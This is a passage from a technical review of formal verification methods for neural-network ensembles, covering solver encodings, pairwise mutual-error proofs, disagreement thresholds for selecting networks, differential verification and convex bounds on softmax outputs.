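Marabou accepts only non-strict inequalities, so Kovács and colleagues encoded "class $j$ beats class $i$" as a lead of at least 0.001. On a few queries, Marabou returned SAT with an input on which both ensembles made the same prediction. They attribute these errors to scores that differed by less than 0.001, but requiring a lead should, if anything, cause the opposite error, because it excludes real disagreements with smaller leads. Ties in the first ensemble could also cause false SAT answers, because the encoding lets either tied class count as the winner, while the prediction software picks one. Rounding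 inside the solver could have the same effect. Running the returned input through the original networks exposes a false SAT, but no comparable check exists for a false UNSAT.

### Averaging logits is not averaging probabilities

The more basic problem with these results is that the formal analysis covers a different ensemble from the one tested. On test images, Kovács and colleagues averaged the members' probabilities. For the formal analysis, they removed the softmax, because Marabou didn't support it, and summed the logits.

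This does not change a single network's predicted class, because the softmax preserves the order of the logits. It also does not change a vote count, since each member votes on its own logits. But it can change the order of the averages. Suppose three members choose between classes A and B, and their logits for A minus their logits for B are 6, −2 and −2.

| Member | Margin for A | Probability of A |
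|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.119 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The average margin favours A, and applying the softmax to the average logits would give A a probability of 0.66. But the average probability of A is 0.41, so an ensemble that averages probabilities picks B. If the first member's margin were 60 instead of 6, the average margin would rise to 18.7 while the average probability stayed at 0.41. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits any one member's influence on the average, but logits have no such limit.

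This matters especially for failed members. A network that never saw the digit 2 in training has probably learned to give that class a very low logit on every image. That logit may outweigh four members that moderately favour 2 when logits are summed, but the failed member can lower the score for 2 by at most one fifth when probabilities are averaged. The analysis may therefore have found counterexamples that don't affect the tested ensemble, and its UNSAT answers don't necessarily hold for that ensemble either.

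A proof that every member picks A throughout the input set covers both rules, because A then has the highest average logit and the highest average probability. The encoding by Kovács and colleagues is correct for an ensemble that averages logits when deployed, except in how it treats ties. For an ensemble that averages probabilities, the encoding must include the softmax, which no finite set of linear constraints and binary variables can describe exactly.

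## Verifying members in pairs

Examining two members at a time keeps the problem small, because every member adds its own unstable ReLUs to an exact encoding. In 2022, Amir and colleagues used Marabou to verify five members together and in pairs, on digit classifiers that each have one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs. Five members together have 150 ReLUs, which allow up to $2^{150}$ patterns of active and inactive units. A pair has 60 ReLUs and at most $2^{60}$ patterns, and five members form only ten pairs. About 35% of the queries about all five members were still running after 24 hours. Only about 1% of the queries about pairs reached their two-hour limit.

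### From pairs to the whole ensemble

A mutual error is an input on which two members are both wrong. The table lists what proofs or counterexamples for pairs of members imply about the whole ensemble within the same input set.

| Result for the pairs | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| No pair has a mutual error | At most one member is wrong on any input | The averaged prediction is right |
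| At least one pair has no mutual error | The members never agree on a wrong class | Most members are right |
| Every pair has a mutual error | Any two members can fail together | Some input fools all members |
| No two outputs differ by more than δ | All outputs lie within an interval of width δ | The outputs are close to the truth |

The second row is the useful one for ruling out confident errors. A unanimous error would require both members of that pair to be wrong, so one successful proof out of ten is enough to rule it out.

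The third row is weak because each pair may fail on a different input. Suppose three members take a number between 0 and 3 as input. Members 1 and 2 are wrong below 1, members 2 and 3 between 1 and 2, and members 1 and 3 above 2. Every pair has a mutual error, but on every input one member is right.

Even the first row doesn't guarantee that the averaged prediction is correct. With two classes, if four members give the correct class a probability of 0.55 and the fifth gives it 0.01, the average is 0.44 and the ensemble predicts the wrong class.

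The bound in the fourth row is exact for the widest gap between any two members. That gap equals the largest pairwise maximum, because maximising over inputs and over pairs gives the same result in either order. For measures that add up several pairs, such as the variance, the pairwise maxima give only a loose bound. Suppose five members have one output each and every pair can differ by at most 1. Adding the squared maxima and dividing by 25 bounds the variance at 0.40. But five numbers within an interval of width 1 have a variance of at most 0.24, and the true maximum may be lower still if the pairs reach their maxima on different inputs.

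### Mutual errors among digit classifiers

Amir and colleagues used pairs to decide which networks belong in an ensemble. They start from agreement points, which are inputs that all members classify alike, and draw a ball around each one. The mutual error score $\mathrm{ME}(i,j)$ is the share of these balls in which members $i$ and $j$ have a mutual error. A member's uniqueness score is one minus its average mutual error score with the $M-1$ others:

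$$\mathrm{US}(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ME}(i,j)$$

They trained ten networks with the same architecture, all between 96.3% and 96.6% accurate, and divided them arbitrarily into two ensembles of five. The agreement points were 200 images of a zero that all ten networks classified correctly. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of the 2,000 combinations of pair and image in each ensemble had a mutual error.

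| Largest change per pixel | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.03 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.04 | 60% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 41% |
| 0.06 | 87% | 59% |

The first ensemble is far more prone to joint errors than the second, although both came from the same training procedure and the first has slightly higher test accuracy (97.8% against 97.3%). Network 2, the most accurate member of the first ensemble, had the lowest uniqueness score at nearly every radius. At radius 0.02, for example, it had 93 mutual errors in 800 queries, a score of 88.4%.

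The scores are optimistic because they count a timeout as the absence of an error. To save time, the queries also checked only whether each network could switch to the class that had ranked second on the original image. They would miss a mutual error involving any other class, so UNSAT in this experiment is a weaker guarantee than the definition implies.

Amir and colleagues then replaced network 2 or network 5 in the first ensemble with network 9, which had a high uniqueness score. On 200 random test images, both new ensembles kept the correct class throughout the ball more often than the original did. The improvement extended to digits other than zero. In a reverse experiment, they replaced either of the two best members of the second ensemble with network 4, and the ensemble became less robust. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

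A second experiment with pictures of clothing gave similar results over two successive swaps, except at one radius, where timeouts distorted the comparison. All the agreement points were coats, and robustness on coats gave little information about robustness on other garments.

The swaps show that the score predicts robustness, but I'm less sure that it measures whether errors are independent. A network that resists small changes on its own will share few errors with any other network. All five candidates from the second ensemble scored higher than network 2 when they replaced it, which fits the simpler explanation that they were individually more robust. Ranking the networks by how often each one fails alone would take smaller queries and help distinguish the two explanations.

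Amir and colleagues also tested whether an attack could replace the verifier. An attack on the averaged output may fool one network by a wide margin without fooling the other. They therefore applied a function to each network's margin for the correct class and minimised the sum. The function equals the margin when the margin is positive and levels off at −1 as the margin becomes more negative, so the search gains little by pushing a network that is already wrong. The 45 pairs, 200 images, six radii and two datasets gave 108,000 cases.

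| Dataset | Mutual errors found by the best attack | Found by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5,574 | 16,826 |
| Clothing | 22,129 | 33,152 |
| Total | 27,703 | 49,978 |

The attack missed two thirds of the digit cases that the verifier found, and one third of the clothing cases. It also made the two digit ensembles look more alike, with average uniqueness scores of 83% and 93%, compared with 55% and 77% from the verifier. Each attack took only a few seconds, and many random restarts would probably have found more errors, so the gap is partly due to the attack's limited search.

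### Proving that members never share a wrong answer

Jonas and Evans instead ask whether all members of an ensemble can be wrong together. Besides averaging, they consider majority votes and unanimity, under which the system accepts a class only if every member picks it. An ensemble is unanimity-robust around an image if no permitted change to the image makes all members pick the same wrong class. If disagreement is used as a warning, this guarantees that after any permitted change, the members either all pick the correct class or disagree and trigger the warning.

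The proof that takes the least computation examines each member separately. If one member is robust, the members cannot all be wrong. To guarantee a correct majority this way, more than half of the members must be individually robust. Verifying pairs falls between separate analysis and full joint analysis, because a robust member has no mutual error with any other member, but a pair can be free of mutual errors even if neither member is robust.

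Jonas and Evans also prove that a certificate that the averaged output always favours the correct class rules out a unanimous error. If every member scored the same wrong class above the correct one, the average of their logits or probabilities would too. Ruling out unanimous errors does not certify the average, because one member that is very confident in a wrong class can outweigh several that are right.

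Their networks were digit classifiers, each trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for only some of the digits. The table gives the share of test images they could certify at that radius.

| Ensemble | Unanimity | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks, five digits each | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Five networks, two digits each | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Ten networks, one digit each | 85.4% | 85.6% |

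A single network trained on all digits reached 72.7%. A certificate for averaging also covers unanimity, yet the unanimity figures are lower than those for averaging, so they presumably come from separate proofs. If so, joint analysis added at most about one percentage point here. The gain may be small because each digit has one network trained to protect it, and proving that network robust is usually enough.

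The same design makes separate proofs ineffective for the majority rule. With five networks, three would have to be robust on the same image, but only one of the five was trained for that image's digit. Jonas and Evans could certify almost no images this way. An ordinary deep ensemble doesn't assign different digits to different networks, so these percentages are of little use for predicting what one could prove about it.

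Most of these certificates use a convex relaxation because the exact MILP encoding was too slow for the convolutional networks. With two small networks and an l1 limit, the exact method finished within four minutes on over 90 of 100 images. In this test, the averaged ensemble withstood larger changes on more images than either network alone.

### The pairwise disagreement threshold

Pairs are also useful where there are no labels to check. In work first published in 2023 and extended in 2024, Amir and colleagues define the pairwise disagreement threshold of two networks as the smallest α for which

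$$d\bigl(f_i(x), f_j(x)\bigr) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

Here $d$ is a distance between outputs and $\mathcal{X}$ is a box that extends beyond the training data. The threshold is the largest disagreement in the box, found by bisection with Marabou as in the previous section. It is 0.6 in the running example.

The thresholds serve to pick networks that will still work outside the training range:

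1. Train several networks that differ only in their random seeds, and keep those that do well on familiar inputs.
2. Compute the threshold for every pair.
3. Give each network a disagreement score, which is the average of its thresholds with the other remaining networks.
4. Drop the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, and repeat from step 3 until the scores are similar or a limit on the number of rounds is reached.

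Amir and colleagues reason that networks that generalise well should resemble one another, because there are far fewer ways to be right than to be wrong. They call this the Karenina hypothesis, after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*.

They tested it on four tasks. Cartpole and Mountain Car are the pole-balancing and valley tasks mentioned earlier, Aurora is the congestion controller, and the arithmetic networks add two of ten input numbers. After the selection, they ran all the networks on unfamiliar inputs to see which were good. The last column gives the chance that a random selection of the same size would have contained no bad network.

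| Task | Good networks | Bad networks | Selected | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 11 | 3, all good | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 12 | 4 | 5, all good | 18% |
| Aurora | 7 | 9 | 3, all good | 6.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 3, all good | 8.3% |

If the four selections were independent random draws, all of them would succeed about once in 59,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. A second batch of Aurora networks with longer training gave the same result. The arithmetic test was easier than it looks, because the pool was the five best and five worst of 50 networks. The method also discarded good networks in every task, which matters less if you need only a few.

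The cost was manageable for networks with so few inputs. Of more than 84,000 queries, only 12 timed out, all of them on Aurora.

The Cartpole and Mountain Car distances place conditions on both outputs. If one condition is that neither output is positive and the other is that neither output is negative, the distances exclude every input on which one controller pushes left and the other pushes right, which would normally count as the worst disagreements.

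### Was the verifier necessary?

Amir and colleagues repeated the selection with gradient attacks instead of the verifier, using three rules for which networks to drop. Each task had 120 pairs.

| Task and attack | Same threshold as the verifier | Lower threshold | No complete result | Bad networks survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, single step | 70 | 50 | 0 | Under one rule of three |
| Aurora, many steps | 104 | 16 | 0 | Under one rule of three |
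| Mountain Car, many steps | 38 | 35 | 47 | Under all three |
| Cartpole, many steps | 56 | 61 | 3 | Under all three |

The attacks did badly where the distance imposes conditions on the outputs. On Aurora, which has no such conditions, the iterative attack was nearly as good as the verifier, and it selected only good networks under the rule described in step 4. The attacks could also have been stronger, since each appears to start only once, from the centre of the box.

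Random sampling worked surprisingly well. On Cartpole, step 4 picked the same three networks as the verifier when it used the largest difference among 1,000 random inputs as the threshold. On Mountain Car and Aurora, sampling sometimes let bad networks through. For over a third of the Mountain Car pairs, none of the 1,000 samples produced an output of the required sign.

For deep ensembles, the most relevant comparison is with ordinary uncertainty estimates. Amir and colleagues measured the variance within all 560 possible groups of three Cartpole networks on 10,000 random inputs. The group with the lowest variance contained a bad network. When they looked at the largest difference between two networks, 1,000 samples were enough, so focusing on the worst input may have helped more on this task than the proof did. But this is only one task with four input variables, and the two selection procedures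 also differed in other ways.

### When agreement is a shared error

The Karenina hypothesis is an assumption about training, and no threshold can confirm it. Suppose the correct output is $t(x)$, all networks share an error $g(x)$, and network $i$ adds an error $e_i(x)$ of its own. Then

$$f_i(x) - f_j(x) = \bigl(t + g + e_i\bigr) - \bigl(t + g + e_j\bigr) = e_i(x) - e_j(x)$$

The shared error cancels however large it is. A bound on disagreement therefore contains no information about it.

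If two networks differ by α on some input, at least one of them is off by α/2 or more, so a high threshold shows that they aren't both accurate. Among the arithmetic networks that the selection removed, the average threshold between two good ones was 180. In a pair with that threshold, at least one network must be wrong by 90 or more somewhere in the box, where correct sums range from −2,000 to 2,000. A low threshold is evidence that both networks are accurate only if shared errors are rare.

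The selection procedure can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose the thresholds among networks A, B and C are all 1, and network D's threshold with each of them is 5. D has a disagreement score of 5 and each of the others has a score of 2.33, so the procedure drops D and keeps the three networks that agree closely. If A, B and C have learned the same mistake and D hasn't, the procedure has removed the only correct network.

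In the 2022 experiments, the two members were correct on 99.7% of the ordinary digits where they agreed. Agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness when someone searches for bad inputs. For the first ensemble, the verifier found an input that fooled both members in 78% of cases at a radius of 0.05, even though every search started from an easy image. In some of these cases, the members may have disagreed by picking different wrong classes.

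For the control and arithmetic tasks, Amir and colleagues compared the thresholds among the good networks they had removed with those among the bad ones. The good networks agreed more closely, by 21% to 63% depending on the task. In the first batch of Aurora networks, the average threshold was 20.7 for the good networks and 26.2 for the bad ones, a modest difference to base a selection on. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee correctness and would fail on problems with several good solutions.

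Networks that share an architecture, dataset or training method can make the same errors. Deliberately training them differently does not always prevent this, since all ten of Jonas and Evans's differently trained networks misread the same digit.

Combining the selected networks into an ensemble can improve accuracy, but choosing members because they agree also narrows their spread. Amir and colleagues combined three arithmetic networks, and on 5,000 unfamiliar inputs the largest error of the average was 35.6, compared with 56.9 for the best single member by that measure. (They list the third selected network as number 10 in one place and number 9 in another, and the ensemble used number 9.) Users could mistake the narrow spread for confidence when it is partly a result of how the members were selected. For uncertainty estimates, it makes more sense to look for members that are each accurate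 but seldom wrong on the same input, as the 2022 study aimed to do.

### Bounding the difference directly

A side-by-side encoding represents the shared input, but approximate methods can lose that connection after a few layers. Each network then accumulates its own approximation error, and subtracting the two final ranges adds the errors. Differential verification avoids this by bounding the difference between the networks at every layer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that does this. Its original use is to check that a pruned or retrained network still behaves like the old one. The basic property it checks is ε-equivalence, which requires the two outputs to differ by less than ε on every permitted input and is closely related to the pairwise disagreement threshold.

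Let $h'$ and $h''$ be the values of the two networks at some layer and $\Delta = h' - h''$ their difference. After the next weighted sum, the difference is

$$W_1 \Delta + (W_1 - W_2)\,h'' + (b_1 - b_2)$$

It stays small if $\Delta$ is small and the two networks have similar weights. A ReLU can't enlarge a difference, because $\lvert \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b) \rvert \le \lvert a - b \rvert$.

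For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ ranges from 0 to 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.1x)$ from 0 to 1.1. Subtracting these ranges bounds the difference between the outputs by 1.1. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by $0.1x$, which is at most 0.1 in size, and ReLU cannot increase that difference. This gives a bound of 0.1, which is the true maximum.

VeryDiff does the calculation with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables that range from −1 to 1. The weighted sums in a network layer can be computed exactly in this form, while each unstable ReLU adds one variable for the approximation error. The tool computes three zonotopes at each layer, one for each network and one for their difference. All three use the same variables, which preserves the relationship between the two networks' values.

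On ε-equivalence, the median speedup over earlier tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the other. Teuber and colleagues attribute the advantage over general verifiers to similarity between the networks' weights, which is a serious restriction for deep ensembles. Members start from different random weights, so there is no reason for unit 7 in one network to resemble unit 7 in another. Even reordering a network's hidden units, which leaves its outputs unchanged, makes the layer-by-layer difference from the original large.

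The running example shows a mild form of the problem. Its members have output weights of 2 and 1, and using the formula with plain intervals gives a range of −0.8 to 1.4 for $f_1 - f_2$. This is tighter than the range of −1.4 to 2 from bounding each member separately, but still wider than the true range of −0.4 to 0.6. Differential verification looks more promising for members that branched off late from one training run, or for comparing an ensemble member with its compressed version.

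The method also didn't help prove that two classifiers always pick the same class. Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a general limit of differential reasoning. Near a boundary between classes, even a tiny difference in the logits can make the networks pick different classes, so a bound on the difference proves that they agree only where one class has a clear lead. They therefore propose a property that accounts for the networks' confidence. For this property, VeryDiff certified more than four times as many queries as α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier.

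*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapts the technique to a single network with two slightly different inputs. Its tool, TwoSafe, is built on VeryDiff and handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs, up from 15 for the previous method. The paper also relaxes the property so that the two predictions must match only if both are confident, on the grounds that a person can review the uncertain ones. The same condition, applied to two ensemble members on one input, would rule out confident disagreement, but two members that are confidently wrong in the same way would satisfy it.

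## Bounding softmax outputs by convex relaxation

An ensemble that averages probabilities uses the softmax, which linear constraints can't encode exactly. A convex relaxation replaces the exact constraints with looser ones, which define a convex set containing every input-output pair the networks can produce and some they can't. The maximum over this larger set is therefore a certified upper bound, and convexity lets a solver find it without splitting into cases.

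### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Suppose a ReLU's input $v$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. Its output $h$ stays at zero up to $v = 0$ and then equals $v$. The smallest convex set that contains this bent line is a triangle:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}$$

The mixed-integer encoding with constants $l$ and $u$ gives the same triangle if its binary variable can take any value from 0 to 1. The largest error is at $v = 0$, where $h$ may reach $-lu/(u-l)$ instead of zero. This error is 0.5 when the range $[l, u]$ is $[-1, 1]$ and 0.05 when it is $[-0.1, 0.1]$. A smaller input set therefore tightens the relaxation, because fewer ReLUs are unstable and their triangles are thinner.

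In the running example, $f_1(x) = 2h_1$ with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $f_2(x) = h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.4)$, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The triangles are

$$\max(0, x) \le h_1 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 1), \qquad \max(0, x + 0.4) \le h_2 \le 0.7\,(x + 1)$$

Separate analysis uses only the range of each output, 0 to 2 for $f_1$ and 0 to 1.4 for $f_2$. The difference $f_1 - f_2$ is then at most 2 − 0 = 2, and $f_2 - f_1$ is at most 1.4, so the bound on the absolute difference is 2.0. Joint analysis keeps $x$ in the formulas:

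$$f_1 - f_2 \;\le\; (x + 1) - (x + 0.4) \;=\; 0.6$$

$$f_2 - f_1 \;\le\; 0.7\,(x + 1) - 2\max(0, x) \;\le\; 0.7\,(x + 1) - 0.7x \;=\; 0.7$$

The last step works because $2\max(0, x)$ is at least $0.7x$ for every $x$. The joint bound is therefore 0.7, and the true maximum is 0.6.

In both lines, $x$ cancels only because the members share it. The whole improvement over 2.0 comes from that cancellation, and the remaining error of 0.1 comes from the second member's triangle relaxation.

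### Bound propagation

A linear program over all the triangles becomes slow for large networks. Bound propagation keeps only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per unit. It starts from the output and substitutes these bounds layer by layer until only the input is left. The output then lies below a linear function of the input, and the dual-norm rule used for first-layer units gives the maximum of that function over a ball. CROWN and DeepPoly are closely related versions of this method.

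The triangle has two lower edges, so the method has to choose a single line to replace them. Any line $h \ge \alpha v$ with α between 0 and 1 is valid. In the running example, this gives the bound $f_2 - f_1 \le 0.7(x + 1) - 2\alpha x$, and its maximum depends heavily on α:

| α | Bound on $f_2 - f_1$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 |

With α = 0, the bound is no better than the one from analyzing each member separately, even though both members share the input. With α = 0.35, it matches the linear program's bound.

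### From logit ranges to probability bounds

Let $d_j = z_j - z_1$ be the lead of class $j$ over class 1. The softmax gives class 1 the probability

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{d_j}}$$

A convex solver needs a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on $p_1$, both as functions of the logits, because the points between two such functions form a convex set. Wei and colleagues derive several such pairs of bounds.

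The simplest pair is constant. If each $d_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, then $p_1$ lies between

$$\underline{p} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{u_j}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline{p} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

These bounds do not depend on where the logits lie within their ranges, so a solver that has only these bounds can combine a high logit for the correct class with the lowest probability that class could have anywhere in those ranges.

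The exponential-reciprocal (ER) bounds treat the softmax as two steps, the sum $q = 1 + \sum_j e^{d_j}$ and the reciprocal $p_1 = 1/q$. A lower bound on $p_1$ requires an overestimate of $q$. Exponentials curve upwards, so the chord between the endpoints of the range lies above the curve. Replacing each exponential with its chord gives

$$L^{\mathrm{ER}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j(d_j)}, \qquad c_j(d) = \frac{(u_j - d)\,e^{l_j} + (d - l_j)\,e^{u_j}}{u_j - l_j}$$

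This is convex because it is the reciprocal of a positive linear function. For the upper bound, the chord lies above the curve $1/q$:

$$U^{\mathrm{ER}} = \overline{p} + \underline{p} - \overline{p}\,\underline{p}\,\Bigl(1 + \sum_j e^{d_j}\Bigr)$$

The exponentials have a negative factor here, so the function is concave.

The log-sum-exp (LSE) bounds start from the logarithm $r = \ln p_1 = -\ln(1 + \sum_j e^{d_j})$, which is concave in the logits. Since $p_1 = e^r$, a chord of the exponential function gives the upper bound

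$$U^{\mathrm{LSE}} = \underline{p} + (\overline{p} - \underline{p})\,\frac{r - \ln \underline{p}}{\ln \overline{p} - \ln \underline{p}}$$

For the lower bound with two classes, the chord of $r$ lies below it, and taking the exponential of that chord gives

$$L^{\mathrm{LSE}} = \underline{p}^{\,t}\;\overline{p}^{\,1-t}, \qquad t = \frac{d_2 - l_2}{u_2 - l_2}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two constant bounds. With two classes, $L^{\mathrm{ER}}$ is their weighted harmonic mean with the same weights. A geometric mean is never smaller than a harmonic mean, so the LSE lower bound is at least as tight. (The published proof reverses this last inequality, but its argument supports the theorem.) The LSE upper bound is at least as tight as the ER upper bound for any number of classes.

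The table compares the bounds for two classes whose logit difference ranges from −2 to 2, at the point where the logits are equal and the true probability is 0.5. The linear bounds come from earlier work on transformers and replace both steps of the ER calculation with straight lines.

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| ER | 0.210 | 0.790 |
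| LSE | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound is worse than the constant one. It needs a straight line that lies below each exponential and stays positive throughout the range. On a wide range, such a line starts at zero, which allows $q = 1$ and therefore a probability of 1. In simulations by Wei and colleagues with 16 classes, the linear upper bound on an improbable class was at least ten times further from the truth than the constant bound. The LSE upper bound was consistently about twice as close to the truth as the ER one.

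With more than two classes, $r$ depends on several variables and no single chord lies below it. Wei and colleagues give two replacements. The first uses chords for the exponentials of the logits themselves:

$$L = \frac{e^{z_1}}{\sum_k \text{chord of } e^{z_k}}$$

The second bound, LSE*, first subtracts the logit of the class with the highest midpoint. The exponents are then mostly negative, where the exponential is flatter and the chord fits better. If that class is class 1, LSE* equals the ER bound.

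Neither the first replacement nor the ER bound is always better. Suppose there are three classes and every logit may vary by ±1. At the centre of the range, the lower bounds on the probability of class 1 are:

| Logits | True value | ER | First LSE form |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.117 | 0.216 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 0.952 | 0.639 |

All these bounds are valid, so a solver can impose several at once.

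### NLL and Brier score as concave problems

The complete problem has one set of variables for the shared input and a separate set for each member's hidden units, logits and probabilities. Linear equations describe the weighted sums and the stable ReLUs, triangle relaxations describe the unstable ReLUs, and the softmax bounds connect logits to probabilities. Each member's probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one. Bound propagation supplies the ranges used to construct the triangle relaxations and softmax bounds.

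To bound the NLL, the solver minimises $\bar p_y$, the averaged probability of the correct class. The objective is linear and the constraints describe a convex set, so every local minimum is a global one. The negative logarithm of the smallest $\bar p_y$ is then an upper bound on the NLL. Because the solver minimises $\bar p_y$, it needs only the lower softmax bound for the correct class.

If each averaged probability $\bar p_k$ lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$, replacing the squares in the Brier score with chords gives

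$$\text{Brier} \;\le\; 1 - 2\bar p_y + \sum_k \bigl[(l_k + u_k)\,\bar p_k - l_k u_k\bigr]$$

The coefficient of $\bar p_y$ is $l_y + u_y - 2$, which is never positive, so the solver lowers the probability of the correct class and raises the others. This requires upper softmax bounds for the wrong classes. The Brier bound therefore contains errors from those bounds and from the chords, in addition to the errors that affect the NLL.

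The published constraints restrict the input to the box of radius ε but not to the range between black and white. The resulting bounds are still valid, but they may be looser than necessary because the box includes pixel values darker than black.

### Results for five-member ensembles

Wei and colleagues tested three ensembles of five fully connected networks on 100 test images each. Even for 2023, these networks were tiny:

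| Ensemble | Hidden layers | ReLUs per member | Accuracy of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, digits | 2 of 10 units | 20 | About 94.5% |
| Large, digits | 3 of 100 units | 300 | About 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 20 units | 60 | 28% to 43% |

The second and third ensembles were trained on attacked inputs. The next table gives average scores for the small digit ensemble, with the best softmax bound in each case. One level is 1/256 of the brightness range. On unchanged images, the NLL is 0.105 and the Brier score is 0.048.

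| Score | Largest change | Attack value | Joint bound | Separate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 2 levels | 0.202 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| NLL | 3 levels | 0.285 | 0.420 | 0.435 |
| NLL | 4 levels | 0.407 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| Brier | 2 levels | 0.061 | 0.131 | 0.136 |
| Brier | 3 levels | 0.073 | 0.234 | 0.240 |
| Brier | 4 levels | 0.104 | 0.403 | 0.412 |

At a radius of two levels, invisible changes found by the attack can nearly double the average NLL. Doubling the radius to four levels widens the gap between the attack value and the bound on the NLL from 0.049 to 0.283, almost sixfold. At four levels, the joint bound is 1.7 times the attack value for the NLL and 3.9 times for the Brier score. The larger ratio for the Brier score is consistent with the extra approximations in its bound, but a weak attack on the Brier score would also widen the gap.

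The large digit ensemble has 15 times as many ReLUs, but its bounds are tighter. On clean inputs, it has an NLL of 0.0150 and a Brier score of 0.0037.

| Largest change | NLL, attack | NLL, bound | Brier, attack | Brier, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.0196 | 0.0210 | 0.0058 | 0.0066 |
| 4 levels | 0.0252 | 0.0326 | 0.0085 | 0.0135 |
| 6 levels | 0.0325 | 0.0585 | 0.0113 | 0.0321 |

At four levels, the NLL bound exceeds the attack value by 29%, compared with 70% for the small ensemble. Adversarial training probably explains the smaller gap, since it discourages large changes in the logits within the ball and so keeps the ranges narrow. But the two ensembles also differ in size and accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The ER and LSE* bounds gave identical results for this ensemble, as one would expect if the correct class had the highest logit range in every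 member on all 100 images.

We can learn little about useful classifiers from the CIFAR-10 results. The clean NLL is 1.538, and the best bounds are 2.014, 2.433 and 2.940 for two, three and four levels. Giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.303, so from three levels on, the proof can't rule out that the ensemble does worse than equal probabilities. The Brier score rises from 0.690 to at most 0.917, 1.114 and 1.324, and equal probabilities would score 0.9. Wei and colleagues report no attack values for this ensemble, so we don't know how far the bounds are from the true worst case.

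Tighter softmax bounds had a modest effect. For the small digit ensemble at four levels, the NLL bound was 0.726 with linear softmax bounds, 0.697 with the ER lower bound and 0.690 with LSE*. The ER result used the LSE upper bound because the solver did not converge with the ER upper bound. The improvement of 0.036 from linear to LSE* is small compared with the gap of 0.283 between the bound and the attack's result. The rest of the gap must come from the triangle relaxations, the remaining softmax error and whatever the attack missed, but the experiment does not separate their contributions.

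### When joint analysis pays off

Joint analysis also tightened the bound only slightly. With LSE* bounds, separate analysis took an average of 42 seconds per digit image on one processor and gave a four-level NLL bound of 0.712, while joint analysis took 92 seconds and gave 0.690. Separate analysis with linear softmax bounds took 3.4 seconds and gave 0.732, so joint analysis with LSE* bounds took 27 times as long to produce a bound 6% lower. These timings come from a general-purpose solver, and the relative times could differ with a specialised one.

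Part of the small gain may not come from the shared input. As Wei and colleagues describe it, separate analysis computes each member's worst score and averages the scores. For the NLL, averaging the members' lowest probabilities before taking the logarithm would give a bound at least as tight without extra computation.

The shared input probably matters so little here because of the choice of objective. A score penalises every member for putting too little probability on the correct class, and an input that hurts one member tends to hurt the others. In the running example with class 2 correct, both members have their worst NLL at $x = 1$, so separate analysis gives the exact answer. For the difference between the same two members, it gives 2.0 instead of 0.6, because maximising the difference means raising one output while lowering the other. Separate analysis can also be loose for scores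 when the members fail on opposite sides of the ball, as in the ensemble of A and B from the first section. Still, joint analysis should generally help more with measures of disagreement than with scores.

Softmax bounds matter more when the softmax is inside the network, as in a transformer's attention layers, because errors there pass through all later layers. Wei and colleagues replaced their curved bounds with tangent planes, which bound propagation can use, and tried to certify the predicted class on 500 digit images. For the largest of three attention networks, at a radius of four levels, the certified share rose from 42.0% with the older linear bounds to 70.8% with LSE*. Across all three networks and three radii, LSE* certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and running all four kinds of bound raised that to 2,628.

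### Averages over a distribution of weights

A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging the softmax output over its distribution of weights. A deep ensemble is the special case with a few equally likely sets of weights. Certifying a Bayesian network is therefore the same problem, except that the sets of weights usually can't be listed.

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, present a general framework for such properties. The specification may concern any function of the network's output distribution, and the input may be random, with a distribution from a permitted set. They split the problem into one maximisation per layer and connect the layers with penalties. The Lagrangian relaxation of an ensemble uses linear penalties in a similar way, but here the penalty can be any function of a layer's values. Every choice of penalties gives a valid upper bound,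 and an ideal choice gives the true maximum but is generally too hard to compute.

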